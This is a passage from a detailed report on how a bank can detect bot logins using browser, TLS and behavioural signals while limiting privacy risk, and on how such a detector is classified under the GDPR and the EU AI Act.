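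False positives are a bigger obstacle. The rules wrongly flagged 3.16% of 2,206 requests from students at the researchers' university, or about 70, which is more than three times the rate the bank allows. The researchers suspect that some students were experimenting with false User-Agent strings, but real customers may do that too. The bank would have to test each rule separately and keep only those that rarely flag customers. It would also have to test them on attacks against its own login page, because the bots in the study were built to inflate advertising figures.

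Venugopalan and colleagues argue that a bot detector needs to find only one contradiction in a browser's attributes and does not have to single out each user, as a tracker does. This is a good argument for the detection rules, but it does not make the underlying data harmless. A script that collects more than 30 attributes, including the font list, has gathered a detailed fingerprint whether or not it finds a contradiction. The bank should choose its rules first and then collect only the attributes they use.

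### Using the TLS handshake alone

The TLS handshake reaches the server without a script, so it is the least intrusive source for an identity check. Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026), in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, trained models on a public database of 227,404 records in the JA4 format, which condenses a handshake into a short code. Their features include the protocol version, the number of encryption options and a hash of the list of options. After they removed well-known harmless crawlers, their best model had an accuracy of 98.6% and an AUC of 0.998. It caught 98% of the bots in the test data and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the other records.

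These figures probably overstate how well the method would work at a bank. The researchers labelled a record as a bad bot if its "application" field contained the word "bot", and they list the same field among the model's inputs. If the model did receive that field, the test partly measured whether it could detect the word that defined the label. The handshake features ranked highest in one of the two models, so they evidently matter, but the paper reports no test without the application field. The records also come from a database and are not a representative sample of logins.

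Even a perfect handshake check cannot distinguish a person from a program that controls the same browser. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in a test of people and 12 automated tools, from simple download programs to AI agents that operate a browser. The test found only 21 different JA4 codes, and automated Chrome shared its codes with Chrome under human control. A code could therefore reveal at most log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits, about a visitor in that sample. Because the handshake describes the software, everyone using that software looks alike, which protects privacy but also lets these bots go undetected.

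| | Kalantari and colleagues | Venugopalan and colleagues | Jarad and Bıçakcı |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 205,000 logged-in sessions at a financial company | 507,080 purchased bot requests; 2,206 from students | 227,404 database records, before removing harmless crawlers |
| Features | 28 property features, compared with the User-Agent string | More than 30 browser attributes, a cookie and the IP address | Parts of the TLS handshake, plus application, system and device fields |
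| Detection | About 2% of takeover-linked sessions | 71% and 77% of bot requests, together with commercial detectors | 98% of bot records |
| False positives | Unknown; about 98% of flagged sessions had no known link to takeover | 3.16% of student requests | 1.2% of other records |
| What the data reveal about users | Mostly browser and version; sometimes an extension or setting | A detailed device fingerprint | Mostly the type of software |

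The detection rates are not comparable across methods because each study tested for something different. The last two rows are more useful to the bank. They show that the method with the most detailed data also had the highest measured false-positive rate, although its test group was small.

### When the browser is genuine

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested how well browser features identify AI agents that use ordinary browsers. Seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts on a test website. The researchers then trained models to classify each visitor as human or as a particular agent. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with how often it is right, and has a maximum of 1. A model using 418 browser features scored 0.82, while one using 50 features of typing, scrolling and mouse movement scored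 0.999. Three of the agents had identical browser fingerprints on a Mac, so those fingerprints could not be used to tell them apart.

The result is a good reason for the bank to test the mouse check it holds in reserve, but not to record every customer's movements, because detection was easier in the study than it would be on a login page. The agents repeated the same three tasks about a thousand times each, and several were easy to recognise because they pasted or inserted text instead of typing it. Bank customers who use password managers do the same. Wang and colleagues also caution that future agents may behave more like people.

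Of the bank's ten signals, the User-Agent string, TLS handshake fingerprint and property counts are the most suitable for checking a browser's identity. The canvas hash and font list could also work, but they reveal far more than the check requires. Comparing the IP address with the browser's time zone would wrongly flag travellers and VPN users. The webdriver flag, mouse path, keystroke timings and motion-sensor readings do not show which browser is running.

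## Protecting and deleting the data that are kept

Even a small set of features leaves records in server logs, backups and training files. The bank can limit what thieves, vendors and its own staff can learn from those records. The simplest measures are usually the most practical on a live login page.

### Computing features on the device

The bank's script can compute a feature in the customer's browser and send only the result. For the mouse path, it would send one number for straightness and discard the coordinates. The bank never receives the full path, so nobody can later search its records for signs of a tremor. The terminal equipment rule still applies.

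However, a bot's operator controls the browser and can send a plausible number without producing any mouse movement, which is easier than faking a whole path. The bank also cannot apply an improved measure to old logins, because it no longer has the coordinates. Nor does the method protect the IP address or the TLS handshake, which reach the server anyway.

### Truncating and hashing an IP address

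Martínez Llamas and colleagues describe two ways to store an IP address in a less revealing form. One is truncation, which replaces the end of the address with zeros, so 134.58.1.123 becomes 134.58.0.0. All 65,536 addresses that begin with 134.58 are stored as that same value, so a thief who steals the log cannot tell from it which connection a customer used.

Truncation also prevents the bank from telling addresses in the same group apart. If a program at 134.58.1.123 tries 400 passwords in ten minutes, all the addresses in its group appear to be involved, and the bank would send codes to innocent customers. Dropping only the last number reduces the group to 256 addresses, which improves detection but weakens privacy. The bank can avoid this trade-off by counting attempts per full address in working memory and writing only the truncated address to its long-term log.

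Hashing turns the IP address into a fixed-length string. The same address always gives the same string, so the bank can still count attempts from each address and tell neighbouring addresses apart. But there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and one graphics card can compute a billion hashes a second, so a thief could try them all in under five seconds. The same attack works on any signal with few possible values, such as a hashed property count, which would take a few thousand guesses at most.

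The remedy is a salt, a random value that the bank combines with the address before hashing. The bank must keep the salt secret and store it apart from the hashes, because a thief who has both can repeat the search. A secret salt hides addresses from anyone who has only the log, but not from the bank.

Changing the salt regularly limits the damage if it leaks, but it also prevents comparison with older records. If the salt changes overnight, an address used in attacks on Monday and Tuesday gets a different hash each day, so the bank can't link the two attacks. It could convert Monday's records only by keeping the original addresses, which would defeat the purpose of hashing them. Martínez Llamas and colleagues add that public lists of attacking addresses come in plain text, so the bank would have to hash every list again under each new salt.

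The bank can avoid most of that work by checking the plain address against the lists when a login arrives and storing only whether it matched. It then misses only addresses that are added to a list after the login. A daily salt is enough for counting recent attempts if the bank keeps the old salt for ten minutes after midnight.

### Sending a vendor hashed fingerprints

If the bank sends a vendor a salted hash of each customer's device fingerprint without the account name, the data are pseudonymised under the GDPR, because linking them to a person requires additional information, which the bank keeps separately. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, which relate to no identifiable person.

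*EDPS v SRB* concerned when pseudonymised data count as personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without having told the people who wrote them. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such data need not be personal data for a recipient like Deloitte, but that the duty to inform people depends on whether the controller can identify them when it collects the data. The Court sent the case back to the General Court.

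The bank can identify its customers when it collects their device fingerprints. It must therefore tell them that it shares data with a vendor, even if the vendor cannot identify anyone.

Whether the vendor holds personal data depends partly on its role. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), data that are personal for a controller are also personal for its processor, because otherwise a company could escape the GDPR by outsourcing. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* calls this position striking because *SRB* concerned data shared with a processor, although the Court could not take that into account. The EDPB accepted comments until 30 October, so the text may change, but a vendor that scores logins on the bank's behalf should assume that the GDPR applies.

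Data that a vendor pools for its own purposes are also unlikely to count as anonymous. In the draft's example, websites send an advertising company pseudonyms derived from device fingerprints, without names or IP addresses. The company can still follow each visitor across sites and treat visitors differently, so the EDPB considers them identifiable. A fraud vendor does much the same when it recognises the same hash at the bank and at a shoe shop.

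If the bank used its own secret salt, the vendor could not match the hash with the shop's but could still recognise a device that returned to the bank. A contract that forbids re-identification would not be enough on its own, because under the draft such bans only supplement technical measures. The bank would come closer to anonymising the data by sending daily totals, such as the number of browser mismatches from each data centre.

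A fraud vendor's service exists so that its clients can treat some visitors differently. The vendor therefore has little basis for objecting that telling two browsers apart is not the same as knowing who uses them, though that objection has some force for a simple visitor counter.

The EDPB's separate guidelines on pseudonymisation date from January 2025, before the judgment. SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025) reports that they treat data as personal if someone could attribute it to an individual by using additional information. After *SRB*, that is too broad for a recipient with no realistic access to that information. The guidelines were still on the Board's work programme for 2026–2027, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. They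 remain useful because they treat pseudonymisation as a safeguard, so the bank can count the hashing in its favour even though the GDPR still applies.

### Deleting records on a schedule

Once records are deleted, they can no longer be stolen or reused for marketing. Under the EDPB draft, immediately anonymising data and deleting the originals also counts in favour of a company that relies on legitimate interest.

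Deleting data early has a drawback, because evidence of fraud often arrives late. EU payment law gives customers up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. This does not justify keeping records of mouse movements for that long, because in such a dispute the bank has to show that the payment was authenticated, and for that it needs its records of the password and code checks.

With invented periods, the bank's schedule might look like this:

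| Signal | What the bank keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Hash with a daily salt; truncated address in the security log | 1 day; 30 days |
| User-Agent string and TLS handshake | Whether they matched | 1 day, or 90 days if the bank asked for a code or blocked the login |
| Property counts | Whether they matched the stated browser | Same |
| Webdriver flag | True or false | Same |
| Canvas hash and font list | Salted hashes, only for customers who agreed to device recognition | Until consent ends, or after 90 days without a login |
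| Mouse path | Nothing; straightness alone if the reserve check is on | 1 day |
| Keystroke timings | A profile, only with explicit consent | Until consent ends |
| Motion-sensor readings | Nothing | – |

If the bank deletes the results of successful logins after a day, it also loses most of the attacks that the detector missed, which are the most useful examples for retraining. The bank can keep the results of a random 1% of these logins for 90 days to estimate how many attacks it misses. The deletion schedule must also cover backups and the vendor's copies.

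For device recognition, the bank can use a different salt for each account. Two accounts used on the same family laptop then have unrelated hashes, so someone who steals the hashes cannot use them to link the accounts, but the bank also cannot see when one fraudster's laptop has opened 50 accounts.

### Training without pooling the data

Federated learning lets several banks train one detector while each keeps its raw login data to itself. A server sends the current model to each bank, which trains it on its own data and returns the changed parameters. The server averages these and repeats the process. This need not make detection much worse if the banks see similar attacks.

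An observer may still be able to infer from the returned parameters whether a particular record was in the training data. Customers' phones could take part in the training instead of banks, but a phone has no record of whether its last login was fraudulent. Bots could also join and send misleading updates.

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise. Let d and d′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

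Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

One person's data can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, often about 0.00001. A smaller ε means more privacy. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10, which guarantees very little. Privacy losses also add up across models, so twelve monthly models with ε = 1 each can reach a total of ε = 12 for a customer whose data are in all of them.

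In local differential privacy, each device adds noise before sending anything, so the server never sees the true value. To report the webdriver flag at ε = 1, a browser would send the true value 73% of the time and the opposite value 27% of the time. If one visit in 100 is automated, browsers would report "true" for about 27% of all visits, and fewer than 3% of those would be bots. The bank could estimate the total number of bots from such data, but it could not judge a single login.

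Martínez Llamas and colleagues suggest adding noise to attributes such as the User-Agent string, but acknowledge that this can hide anomalies. The noise would destroy the evidence needed by checks that look for contradictions between attributes.

In the central version, a trusted server adds noise only after combining everyone's contributions, so it can add much less noise. This protects customers from people who later obtain the model, but not from the server.

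### What FP-Fed achieved

In *FP-Fed*, Annamalai, Bilogrevic and De Cristofaro (2023) combined federated learning with central differential privacy to detect website scripts that fingerprint visitors. Their system does not detect fraudsters or bots. They collected 181,633 scripts from 18,300 popular websites and divided the training scripts among simulated browser users. Of the scripts collected, 752 (0.41%) met their definition of fingerprinting.

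The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of flagged scripts that are flagged correctly as the detector catches more of the scripts it is meant to find. A perfect detector scores 1, while random guessing would score about 0.004 here.

| Training with all 1,514 features | Score |
|---|---|
| One user's data alone | 0.78 |
| A million users, ε = 1 | 0.86 |
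| A million users, ε = 10 | 0.95 |
| All data in one place, no added noise | 0.97 |

A reduced set of 149 features still scored above 0.8 at ε = 1, comparable to the full set. It combined 109 counts that Chrome can record by itself with 40 features chosen for their importance to the model. The 109 counts alone scored below 0.6 even at ε = 10, so the higher score depended on the other 40. Using fewer features can help because the system adds noise to each feature's mean and variance, so more features mean more noise. A bank that has already cut its feature list may therefore lose less accuracy from private training.

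The results depend heavily on scale. With 10,000 users, the full model scored below 0.7 at ε = 1, so a group of 20 banks could not hide each member's contribution without too large a drop in performance. A bank with a million customers could instead train on its own servers and limit each customer's influence. Its model would learn about new fraud more slowly, because an attack seen on only three accounts would barely change it.

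Labels are another obstacle. Annamalai and colleagues assigned them with fixed rules that a browser can apply by itself, but a bank learns about fraud from investigations and complaints.

### Whether a trained model contains personal data

A model can outlast the records used to train it. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from the model, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant.

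How much a model can reveal about customers depends on its type. A model with one weight for each of three yes-or-no features can hardly reveal anything about an individual customer, but a nearest-neighbour model contains its training records, and a typing recogniser needs a profile of each customer.

For less obvious cases, the EDPB draft on anonymisation offers a test that compares what someone can infer with and without a person's record in the original data. If a model predicts a customer's tremor equally well when trained without that customer's logins, it has learned a general pattern and not that customer's data. The model reveals something about the customer if the prediction works only when the logins were included. Differential privacy limits this difference, so a small ε is good evidence that a model is anonymous.

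Knowing that someone was in the training data can itself reveal something about them. If the bank trained a model only on victims of fraud, correctly guessing that a customer was included would show that they had been defrauded. If a model fails these tests, the bank has to treat the model as personal data and set a deletion date for it too.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a vendor calculate a score without seeing the features. The bank encrypts them, the vendor computes on the encrypted values, and only the bank can decrypt the result. The bank can still see the features. In principle the method loses little accuracy, but Martínez Llamas and colleagues warn that fully homomorphic encryption can be orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation, which is a serious problem when a customer is waiting to log in.

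Secure multi-party computation splits each value between several servers. To share a property count of 312, the bank could send 7,845 to one server and 2,467 to another. The two numbers add up to 10,312, and the servers keep only the last four digits, 0312. Each number looks random on its own. Martínez Llamas and colleagues give an example in which one server receives "Windows" and another "Chrome 131.0", but that would reveal part of the fingerprint to each server. The method fails if the servers collude, and the messages between them add delay.

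Both techniques suit overnight analysis better than live login checks. Two banks could use multi-party computation to find attacking addresses that appear in both their logs without revealing the rest. Encryption does not record who used the data or why, so a bank still needs access logs and audits.

### Replacing signals with anonymous tokens

The bank could collect fewer signals if another party vouched for the visitor. In Privacy Pass, a protocol the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2024, an attester checks the visitor, for example by confirming that their phone is genuine or that they have solved a puzzle. An issuer then signs a token, which the browser presents to the bank.

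One version uses a blind signature. In simplified form, the browser chooses random numbers m and r and sends the issuer m × rᵉ, where e is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer applies its secret exponent d and returns mᵈ × r, with all calculations modulo a large number N. The browser divides by r, which leaves the signature mᵈ. The bank can verify it with the public key, but the issuer has never seen m, so the two cannot tell which visitor received the token even if they compare their numbers.

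A token could replace the webdriver flag or a canvas check, but it proves only that a device or person passed the attester's test. Bot operators can pass that test by using racks of real phones or paying people to solve puzzles. A token also doesn't show that the visitor owns the account, so the bank still has to count failed logins. Requesting a token from the browser probably counts as access under the terminal equipment rule, although the security exception may cover it.

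The main objection is that a few companies could decide which visitors get a token, and therefore which devices work smoothly on the web. Apple has built the technology into its devices since 2022, with internet infrastructure companies such as Cloudflare issuing the tokens. Adding issuers would spread that power but reduce privacy, because the choice of issuer reveals something about the visitor. With 16 equally popular issuers, it reveals 4 bits of information.

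People with old phones, modified operating systems or rare browsers may get no token at all. In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request confirmation from a device that its browser could be trusted. Critics feared that sites would shut out independent browsers, and Google dropped the proposal that year. The bank can reduce this risk by accepting a token in place of a check but never requiring a token. However, if most customers have tokens, those without them will have to enter codes more often.

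## Where the detector falls under the AI Act

The AI Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Two banks that collect the same signals can therefore have very different duties. To classify its detector, a bank can answer four questions in order:

1. Is the detector an AI system?
2. Does Article 5 ban what it does?
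3. Does Annex III list its purpose among the high-risk uses?
4. If so, does an exclusion or exception apply?

Annex III covers eight areas, from biometrics to the courts, and its list is exhaustive. A detector is not high-risk unless Annex III lists its purpose, even though one that wrongly locks thousands of customers out of their accounts can do more harm than some listed systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human reviewer does not change a system's class, because it does not change the system's purpose.

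### AI systems, providers and deployers

Article 3(1) of the AI Act, as currently worded in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A trained detector does this. A rule that locks an account after ten wrong passwords probably does not, because Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules people have written. Martínez Llamas and colleagues interpret the definition as covering more rule-based systems. That is right for software that reasons from encoded knowledge, but a fixed threshold infers nothing. If the bank combines fixed-threshold rules with a trained model, it should classify them together, since the Commission treats linked components as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision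 about someone.

The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds and uses its own detector is both. AFME, a trade association for Europe's financial markets, expects financial institutions to be deployers in most cases. But under Article 25, a deployer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

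### A wider definition of biometric data

Article 3(34) of the AI Act defines biometric data without the GDPR's condition that the data allow or confirm unique identification. The Commission considers the omission deliberate, because the Act also regulates systems that sort people or infer their emotions without identifying them. The Commission includes keystrokes, click patterns and gait among behavioural biometrics.

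The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices already applied this definition to typing. Under those guidelines, a system that infers emotions from how someone types uses biometric data, but one that infers them from the content of the text does not. The 2026 draft repeats both examples. An average key hold time can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act even if thousands of customers share it. A bank could argue that Recital 14 ties the Act's term to the GDPR's definition, but the words missing from the Act's definition make this argument weak.

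Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) warns that systems that use keystroke dynamics or click patterns for authentication or fraud detection may be high-risk. The warning is useful for vendors that do not think of their products as biometric. But using biometric data makes a system high-risk only if the system also identifies people remotely, categorises them by sensitive traits, or recognises emotions, which are the three uses Annex III lists under biometrics.

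Of the bank's ten signals, only the mouse path, keystroke timings and motion-sensor readings can yield biometric data, so a detector that uses only the other seven cannot be high-risk on biometric grounds.

### Practices the Act bans

Article 5(1)(f) bans inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover customers logging in to their bank accounts, because the bank is neither their employer nor their school. The bank's own staff are at work when they log in to its systems, so the bank may not infer from their typing that they are stressed or angry. Fraud prevention does not qualify as a safety reason, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines limit that exception to protecting life and health. A university that used the same software to watch students during online exams would face the same ban.

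Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or philosophical convictions, whether they belong to a trade union, or facts about their sex life or sexual orientation. A fraud team does not need to infer any of these. The bank would break the rule if, for example, a model guessed customers' race from their typing to flag those whose guessed race did not seem to match the name on the account.

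The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) covers evaluations of people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. Martínez Llamas and colleagues think a bot detector might meet this test if online behaviour led to the denial of other essential services. A score for one login that is deleted the next day is far from meeting it, but a "trust score" that the bank built up over years of logins and sold to landlords would be much closer.

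Article 5(1)(d) bans predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. Martínez Llamas and colleagues think this could matter only if bot detection led to criminal charges, but the provision does not mention charges. It is better to distinguish detecting an attack from predicting a person's conduct. A false browser identity is evidence about the current login, whereas a model that predicted from typing style alone which new customers would later commit fraud would risk breaching the ban.

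The remaining bans have little bearing on a login page. The ban on real-time biometric identification, for instance, covers only its use by law enforcement in physical places. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), two new bans, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, have applied since 2 December 2026.

### Recognising a person by their typing

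Point 1(a) of Annex III lists remote biometric identification systems, which are intended to identify people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that someone is who they claim to be.

The bank's keystroke comparison is probably verification, which Article 3(36) defines as a one-to-one comparison with biometric data provided earlier. The Commission's draft lists logging in to an online bank account among its examples of systems outside point 1(a). Elsewhere, the draft describes verification more narrowly, with the stored profile either on the person's own device or in an encrypted database to which only that person holds the key. The bank's system does not fit that description because it keeps the profiles on the bank's own server. But neither Article 3(36) nor Annex III contains any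 such storage condition, and the draft defines identification as a comparison with every record in the database, which a one-to-one check does not make.

The bank should not rely on the argument that its customers are actively involved. The Commission expects people to present themselves consciously to a sensor and does not consider it enough to inform them. A customer typing a password is not consciously showing the bank how they type.

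Searching for known fraudsters, however, closely matches one of the Commission's examples of remote identification, in which software finds the person typing a fraudulent message by comparing their typing rhythm with stored profiles. Adding such a search to a permitted check also removes the exclusion. An automated border gate performs verification when it compares a traveller's face with their passport photo, but it performs remote identification if it also compares the face with a criminal database. The same would apply to a bank that compared each customer's typing with both their own profile and those of 500 fraudsters.

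The bank might cite another of the Commission's examples, a stadium that checks faces at the entrance against a list of banned fans. The Commission does not consider this remote identification, because visitors have to step in front of the camera to get in. A login page is also an entrance, but stadium visitors can see what the camera is for, while bank customers may not know that their typing is being analysed. The comparison would be stronger if the bank asked customers to type a set phrase and told them it would use their typing to recognise them.

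Martínez Llamas and colleagues conclude that a bot detector needs certification only if it identifies individuals or if an operator deploys it in critical infrastructure. They equate identifying people with singling them out. They are right about the fraudster search, but singling someone out is too broad a test. A canvas hash can single out one customer's laptop, but it is not biometric data, so recognising the laptop is not remote biometric identification. They also omit other uses that can make a detector high-risk, including recognising emotions, inferring illness and assessing credit.

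### Emotions, intentions and illness

Point 1(c) of Annex III lists emotion recognition, which under Article 3(39) means identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. The system does not have to identify the person. The Commission's examples include a call centre that infers from customers' voices whether they are angry.

In many scams the customer makes the payment while the criminal gives instructions by phone, so the browser and the typing are both genuine. A model might detect fear or hesitation in the customer's typing and stop the transfer. Even for this purpose, the system would fall under point 1(c) of Annex III, which covers emotion recognition, because the Annex's fraud exception applies only to credit scoring. The published evidence for recognising emotions from typing is also weak, and the bank can look for a new payee or an unusual amount instead.

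The word "intentions" could affect ordinary fraud detectors too. The Commission wants it read broadly, and gives the example of a police camera that uses posture and movement to assess how likely someone is to start a fight. A model that infers "intent to defraud" from mouse movements is uncomfortably close to that example. Testing whether a program is moving the mouse does not infer anyone's intention. The bank should therefore define its model's target as "automated login", and should not buy a behavioural product described in its documentation as detecting intent.

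Under Recital 18, merely detecting a movement is not emotion recognition, so the bank may record that a customer paused for four seconds before confirming a transfer. The model performs emotion recognition if it uses the pause to infer that the customer is afraid. Fatigue and pain do not count as emotions because they are physical states.

Point 1(b) covers biometric categorisation by sensitive traits where Article 5 does not already ban it, mainly categorisation by health, ethnic origin and genetic data. A detector that infers a tremor from the mouse path and groups customers by it would be high-risk, even if the bank only wanted to spare those customers false positives. The Act exempts categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The bank would find this hard to show, since it could let customers turn the mouse check off. Age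 and sex are not on the list of sensitive traits, so estimating either from keystrokes is not high-risk under point 1(b).

### Credit scoring and financial fraud

Point 5(b) lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. A login detector that does neither falls outside point 5(b) even without the exception.

The exception matters when the bank's loan department wants to use the detector's score. Under the Commission's draft, fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, but such a system remains outside point 5(b) even if its output may later be used in a credit assessment. A bank could read this as permission to feed login scores into its lending model.

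It would be unwise for a bank to reuse a fraud detector's score in its lending model. If the bank rejects a loan application because it comes from a browser with a false identity and the applicant is probably an impostor, it is detecting fraud. If it instead learns that customers with high login scores repay less often, and raises their estimated risk of default, the score helps evaluate creditworthiness. The lending model is high-risk with or without the score. Because the Commission treats linked components as one system, the bank should expect the detector to be classified as high-risk too. If the detector came from a vendor that sold it only for fraud prevention, the bank would also become its provider under Article 25. The bank would still have to explain under the GDPR why it may use security data for lending.

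### Critical infrastructure and the weight of recitals

Point 2 of Annex III lists safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Banking is not on this list. A bank's cloud provider may be, but the Commission would apply point 2 only if a member state has formally identified the provider as a critical entity and the component protects the infrastructure from physical harm. A bot detector on a cloud provider's login page protects accounts and data. The phrase "deployed in critical infrastructures", which Martínez Llamas and colleagues use, is therefore too broad.

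The 2026 amendments support this narrower reading. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.

Three recitals also seem to support treating detectors as not high-risk. Recital 54 treats biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity and personal data protection as not high-risk. Recital 55 does not count components used solely for cybersecurity as safety components. Recital 58 treats systems as not high-risk if EU law provides for their use in detecting fraud in financial services.

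Recitals explain a law but are not binding by themselves. In *Nilsson* (1998), the CJEU held that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from a law's provisions. A recital therefore helps most when it clarifies an unclear term in an article. Recital 55 clarifies "safety component", and on that basis the Commission places software that detects unauthorised access outside point 2.

Recital 54 is harder to use because Annex III has no general exclusion for cybersecurity under biometrics. The Commission accepts the recital, but its example is software that anonymises personal data. It classes searching for a fraudster by typing patterns as remote identification, so a bank that relied on Recital 54 for such a search would be using the preamble to exempt a use that the annex lists. The Commission takes Recital 58 to mean that fraud detection is generally not high-risk, but the recital mentions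 only systems for which EU law provides. It may cover the transaction monitoring that payment law requires, but it is less clear that it covers every extra signal a bank chooses to add.

### Four versions of the bank's detector

| Version | Banned? | Annex III | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot check using the webdriver flag, property counts, User-Agent string, TLS handshake and login attempts per IP address | No | Not listed | Not high-risk |
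| The same, plus a comparison of typing with the customer's own profile | No | Point 1(a) excludes verification | Not high-risk, unless the bank also searches fraudsters' profiles |
| The same bot check, plus a model that infers fear or stress from typing | Yes for staff at work; no for customers | Point 1(c), emotion recognition | High-risk for customers |
| The same bot check, with its score used to assess loan applicants | No, if the treatment is related and proportionate | Point 5(b), creditworthiness | High-risk |

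Adding the mouse check the bank holds in reserve would not change the result for the bot check. The straightness of a mouse path may be biometric data under the Act's wide definition, but the bank would use it only to distinguish people from programs.

A provider can exempt a system listed in Annex III if the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment, among other cases. The exemption will rarely help with the two high-risk versions, because it excludes profiling, which includes evaluating someone's behaviour, reliability or economic situation, and because the Commission does not regard scoring as a narrow procedural task. As Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) points out, a provider using the exemption must also document its assessment and register the system in a public database.

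### What a high-risk version would have to do

Under Article 10, the data used to train and test a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the setting where the system will be used. An emotion model trained on students at desktop keyboards would not meet this standard if the customers were in their seventies and using phones. The provider must also examine the data for bias, which may require knowing who has a disability.

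The new Article 4a allows the use of special-category data for this purpose where strictly necessary. It replaces a similar provision in Article 10 and sets these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- The provider limits reuse and protects the data with current security measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
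- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may use Article 4a under the same conditions, but it does not require them to test for bias. The bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. If the bank tests how its mouse check treats customers with a tremor, Article 4a would not justify searching every customer's mouse path for signs of illness when a test with 120 volunteers could provide the answer. If a vendor built the detector, the bank could run the test itself and send the vendor only the overall error rates.

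The Act's logging rules may conflict with early deletion. A high-risk system must record events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The bank had planned to delete most results after a day. For remote identification, the log must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The bank would therefore have to keep the typing data of every customer it wrongly matched in a search for fraudsters. For other systems, the Act does not require a log of every raw signal, so the bank should record the score, the model version and the computed features if these are enough to investigate an error.

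The human oversight rules would make the fraudster search impractical at login. Article 14 requires people to be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system. For remote identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the bank acts on it. If the bank compared 10,000 logins a day with one fraudster's profile, at the 2.2% error rate of the keyboard experiment in *TypeNet*, about 220 innocent customers would match each day, and two people would have to check each match.

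Under Article 15, a high-risk system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, and the provider must state its accuracy in the instructions. Relying on features that a bot can easily fake makes these requirements harder to meet. The provider also needs a risk management system, technical documentation and a quality management system.

The assessment required before launch depends on the version of the detector. A provider of a biometric system can assess its own compliance only if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise, an outside body must be involved. Martínez Llamas and colleagues describe outside assessment as the rule for all high-risk systems without such standards, but under Article 43 providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance whether or not they apply them. Before using the credit-scoring version, a private bank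 must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which Article 27 does not normally require of it for emotion recognition.

### Dates and the status of the guidelines

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the duty to train staff |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans on sexual and child abuse material |
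| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems in regulated products |

The December 2027 date covers biometrics and, according to the National Law Review, credit assessment. A high-risk system already in use by then comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly. A bank may not be exempt for long, because fraud teams often redesign their models when attacks change.

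The European Commission was due to publish its guidelines on high-risk systems by 2 February 2026. It released a draft for consultation on 19 May, and no final version had appeared by early December. Secure Privacy calls the draft the reference text for classification decisions until the duties begin. The draft is the best available guide to how authorities may interpret the Act, but it does not bind courts and the Commission may change it. AFME, for example, suggests that a system should count as suitable for a high-risk use only if someone has expressly indicated that use. The bank should record which version it relied on and classify the detector again when the final text appears.

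### What applies to a detector that is not high-risk

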